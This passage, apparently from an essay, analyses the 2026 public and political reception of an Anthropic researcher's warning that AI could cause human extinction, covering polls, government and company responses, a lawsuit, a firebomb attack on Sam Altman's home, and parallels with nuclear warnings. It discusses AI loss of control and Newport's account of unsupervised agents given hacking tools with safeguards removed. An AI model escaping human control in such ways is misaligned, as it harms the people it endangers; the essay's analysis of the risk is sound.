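The Next Web's *AI researchers back an extinction warning as the Pentagon rejects it* reports the wider response. Paul Christiano, a former head of safety at the US government's center for AI standards, wrote that a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control could come very soon and that most people could die. OpenAI announced that he was joining the board of its nonprofit foundation. Hinton told the BBC that a 10 percent risk of extinction was not an unreasonable estimate. Gary Marcus, an AI researcher who takes the risk of cyberattacks and disinformation seriously,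 said he knew of no realistic scenario in which AI killed all humans.

Coxon denied that his warning was a marketing stunt. He told Axios that he had left two months before his Anthropic shares would have vested, so he had nothing to gain from raising the company's value. He also wrote that many executives and senior researchers tone down their language for the press and express their fear in private, which is the opposite of what an advertiser would do. This is only Coxon's account, but Hubinger and Marks still worked at Anthropic when they supported him.

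In the Politico poll, about half of Americans thought AI leaders were sincere when they warned of extinction, while 26 percent called the warnings marketing. Yet 74 percent told Quinnipiac that they had little or no trust in those leaders. People can hold both opinions, because it is reasonable to believe someone you otherwise distrust when they say something unflattering about themselves.

This agreement showed what people at the companies believe. VandeHei and Allen thought it reckless to ignore the insiders, but also called their warnings "impossible to validate or appraise". The posts gave a probability and a time frame, which the 2023 statement did not, but no new evidence that outsiders could check.

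Coxon's argument was not new either, so novelty cannot explain why he had about 25 times as many views as Leike. Lichtenberg offers two explanations. One is that Americans had turned against data centers in early 2026 and were ready to hear bad news about the companies that use them. The other is what Timur Kuran and Cass Sunstein call an availability cascade, in which repetition makes a claim seem more plausible, whether or not it is true. If either explanation is right, the size of Coxon's audience is not evidence of how great the danger is.

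Resentment of data centers resembles the earlier fear of fallout in milk, which faded once nuclear testing moved underground. Quinnipiac found that 72 percent of Americans opposed an AI data center in their community. Tamilla Triantoro, a Quinnipiac professor of business analytics, told EconoTimes that AI faces a test of public acceptance "when it acquires a physical address". Most opponents are probably not thinking about extinction, since 77 percent of respondents in a Reuters/Ipsos survey worried about electricity prices. Whatever their reasons, blocking enough data centers would slow AI development, whereas moving nuclear tests underground did not slow the arms race.

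### Newport's protest

Unlike most critics of the warnings, who tell people to calm down, Cal Newport told them to get angry. The day after Coxon resigned, Newport wrote in *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay* that employees of an American company were describing a weapon of mass destruction that they probably couldn't keep from going off by accident and had no interest in stopping.

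Newport doesn't believe that language models will become superintelligent. He thinks the real danger comes from a narrow class of agents, programs that repeatedly ask a language model what to do next and then do it. They become hazardous when a company gives them hacking tools, removes the safeguards and lets them run unsupervised for days. He proposes that companies stop building that kind of agent, which he says would cost Anthropic and OpenAI almost no projected revenue. He suspects they keep building them because of a quasi-religious hope that superintelligence will save the world.

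Newport overstates what the employees said. Neither Hubinger nor Marks called AI a weapon or said they had no interest in stopping, and Hubinger wrote that Anthropic was trying its best. Newport also gives no figures for his claim about revenue, and agents that work for long periods without help are part of what the companies sell. But his question is a good one, because "we are trying our best" is a strange reason to keep making a product that you believe has a one-in-ten chance of killing everybody. If he is right that stopping would cost the companies so little, they cannot blame competition for continuing.

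### Washington's response

Emil Michael, the Defense Department's chief technology officer, rejected the warning within days. He said it was easy to get caught up in "this sort of doom loop", and that the free market, cooperation within the industry and engagement with government could reduce the harms. Michael was not a neutral judge, because his department was in court with Anthropic over limits on the military use of its models and had already moved about 90 percent of its classified AI work to other companies.

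On 10 September, reporters asked President Trump whether he was concerned that AI could lead to human extinction. "No, I don't have any," he replied (Constantin 2026, *Trump waves off AI extinction fears, EU wants global rules*). He worried that America might lose the race with China. Four days later, he called the fear that AI would destroy humanity a "hoax", the Associated Press reported.

Karl Jaspers had been unwilling to rule out risking human extinction to avoid totalitarian rule. Trump's answer seems similar, but he avoided the dilemma because he compared defeat by China with a danger he considered imaginary. Someone who took both dangers seriously would have to say how much risk of extinction they would accept for a lead over China.

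Members of Congress from both parties were more alarmed. Senator Ted Cruz, a Republican, called the risk "scary as hell". Senator Bernie Sanders said he would introduce a bill to pause AI development and ban superintelligence. Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat, promoted the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill on oversight of advanced models. David Sacks, who chairs the president's council of science advisers, demanded that Anthropic postpone its stock market listing pending an investigation of Coxon's claims.

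Polls showed some public support for these politicians' views, though more for slowing AI down than for stopping it. In the Politico poll, 48 percent wanted to pause development and 31 percent wanted to continue it. In Quinnipiac's, 86 percent backed independent safety standards even if they slowed AI down, but only 30 percent wanted companies to stop building powerful systems until their safety could be evaluated. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) also found a preference for slowing AI over stopping it. In October, 64 percent told AP-NORC that AI was developing too fast, Bull (2026) reports in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*.

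Trump's tone then changed. On 4 October, the Washington Examiner reported, he announced that Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, would lead an AI task force called the Super Intelligence Force. In early November, according to Reuters, he told reporters that he didn't mind guardrails as long as they did not leave the country far behind China. But on 19 November, Bloomberg reported, he told foreign leaders that his government opposed "any form of robust regulation". The task force was a step, but Trump's statements about the danger had changed much more than his willingness to act on it.

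### The companies and the courts

Soon after Coxon's post, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay urging the leading American AI companies to slow down together. *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* (Landymore, 2026) notes that Elon Musk and Sam Altman endorsed the essay. People who feel trapped by competition would be expected to support such a proposal, but endorsing it does not commit them to slowing down.

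On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, until January, to improve security and alignment. He said that no incident had prompted the delay, and smaller research projects continued. Forecasters at the AI Futures Project, a group that models the pace of AI development, estimated that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days.

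The estimate suggests that a company that slows down alone achieves little, as the companies have always said. But the delay counts against their excuse, since Anthropic slowed down without a treaty or a promise from its rivals and expected to survive. A six-week delay can't show whether a company would give up anything it could not recover. A longer delay, or a refusal to train a particular model, would be a much better test.

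Opponents of the companies began to use the warnings against them. On 12 November, Claims Journal reported, Public Citizen and other nonprofits sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco, seeking to block further development of the most advanced models. The plaintiffs rely on California's laws against unfair business practices and cite the companies' leaders on the threat to humanity. Whatever the court decides, the suit weakens the idea that talk of extinction is free advertising, because it shows that such talk can create legal risk for the companies.

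### Coxon and Eatherly

In his essay for Compact, Bellafiore compared Claude Eatherly with employees of AI companies in general. Extending the comparison to Coxon is an inference, and the two men are more different than alike. Both did one part of the work on a large technical project and later told the public it was terrible. But Eatherly spoke about a city his side had already destroyed, and most people heard him through Anders, who edited the letters and suggested some of the words. Coxon warned of a catastrophe that may never happen, and he chose when to speak and did so without an intermediary.

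Anders called Eatherly guiltlessly guilty because Eatherly had not grasped what he was helping to do. Coxon can't use that excuse for any work he did after he came to believe it might kill everyone, and neither can the colleagues who share his belief but stayed. If they are right about the danger, those who stayed are knowingly contributing to it.

Coxon's story is easier to check than Eatherly's. Eatherly's crewmates and relatives contradicted parts of his account, and nobody could separate his conscience from his illness. Coxon's main factual claim was about what his colleagues believed, and several of them confirmed it under their own names within hours. As with Eatherly, though, the dramatic personal story attracts attention that the underlying question deserves more.

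Coxon gave up his job and told others why, so he resembles a participant in the product strike Anders later proposed more than he resembles Eatherly. Anders thought a strike by individuals would be pointless, and he was probably right about its effect on the work, since Anthropic can replace one researcher. Coxon's explanation had a larger effect than his departure.

### The attack on Sam Altman's home

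In April 2026 a man attacked Altman's home with a Molotov cocktail, which reached only the driveway gate. According to newellstreet, he carried a letter that made clear he meant to kill Altman, and other papers in which he argued that AI companies were driving humanity to almost certain extinction. He had published a post about this a couple of months earlier.

newellstreet calls the attack extreme but observes that the attacker's beliefs were not far from those of many leading figures in the field. This is uncomfortable for people who warn of extinction, though it also shows that the belief is not enough to explain the violence, since thousands of people hold it and do not throw firebombs. What the best-known of them asked for in 2026 was lawful: the July letter wanted government tools for pacing AI, and Amodei wanted companies to slow down together.

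Late in life, Anders defended killing people who are prepared to kill mankind, so he would have found it harder to condemn the attacker. But his argument fails here, as it did with nuclear weapons, because the people in charge are replaceable. OpenAI would have appointed another chief executive, and its rivals would not have paused. Even someone certain that AI will kill everyone needs a reason to think that a particular murder would prevent it. The attack was more likely to make everyone who gives the same warning look dangerous.

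### Comparison with the reception of nuclear warnings

The history of nuclear warnings suggested six features to look for. One was that attention turns to the messenger, and this has happened again, though less viciously than when an American official smeared the Japanese fishermen whom fallout had poisoned. Critics asked what Coxon and Anthropic stood to gain, and Sacks responded with a demand about the company's shares, but most of the public didn't join in. The questions were fair ones to ask about a firm that was about to sell stock, and Coxon had an answer to the one about money.

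Adenauer had questioned his critics' competence, but in 2026 many of the people warning about AI were experts, and the officials who disagreed with them cited the free market and China instead. Secrecy, which once shielded nuclear strategists from criticism, is now used to support the warnings. VandeHei and Allen argue that insiders deserve a hearing partly because they have seen models the public has not. Anders would have objected to this too, because an outsider can't check what a researcher has seen in an unreleased model any more than he could check a classified war plan.

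Accusations of hysteria have clearly recurred. Critics use "doom loop" and "hoax" to dismiss warnings about AI, just as the American ambassador used "uncontrolled masochism" to dismiss Japanese alarm about the bomb. This is weak evidence that AI and the bomb are especially alike, because people who warn about almost anything get the same reply, including those whose alarms turn out to be false.

Public interest has so far produced little binding federal policy. Large majorities favor safety standards, and several bills are before Congress, but the president opposes robust regulation and most voters care more about prices. Similarly, most Americans wanted a shelter law in 1960 and never got one. But Coxon had resigned less than three months before the beginning of December, and even popular laws usually take longer than that to pass.

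It is also too early to say whether governments will reach limited agreements. The nuclear test that poisoned the fishermen took place in 1954, and the treaty that moved testing underground came nine years later. A similar delay after the May 2023 statement would put the first AI treaty in 2032. This comparison could be too optimistic or too pessimistic. Seismographs and air samples could detect many nuclear tests from abroad, while a government would find it harder to notice a training run in another country's data center. On the other hand, public concern about AI has already recovered from one slump without a treaty.

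The last feature was that some people who warn become more radical when they see no results, while others move on. The attack on Altman's home is one radical case, though the attacker does not seem to have spent years in failed campaigns as Anders had. Coxon's resignation, the lawsuit and Sanders's call for a ban are more confrontational than the Center for AI Safety's single-sentence statement of 2023, but they are lawful, and different people are behind them. The public moved on in 2024, but Hinton, Yudkowsky and Soares did not. People who warn about AI have not yet faced a rival cause as large as the Vietnam War was for American antinuclear activists.
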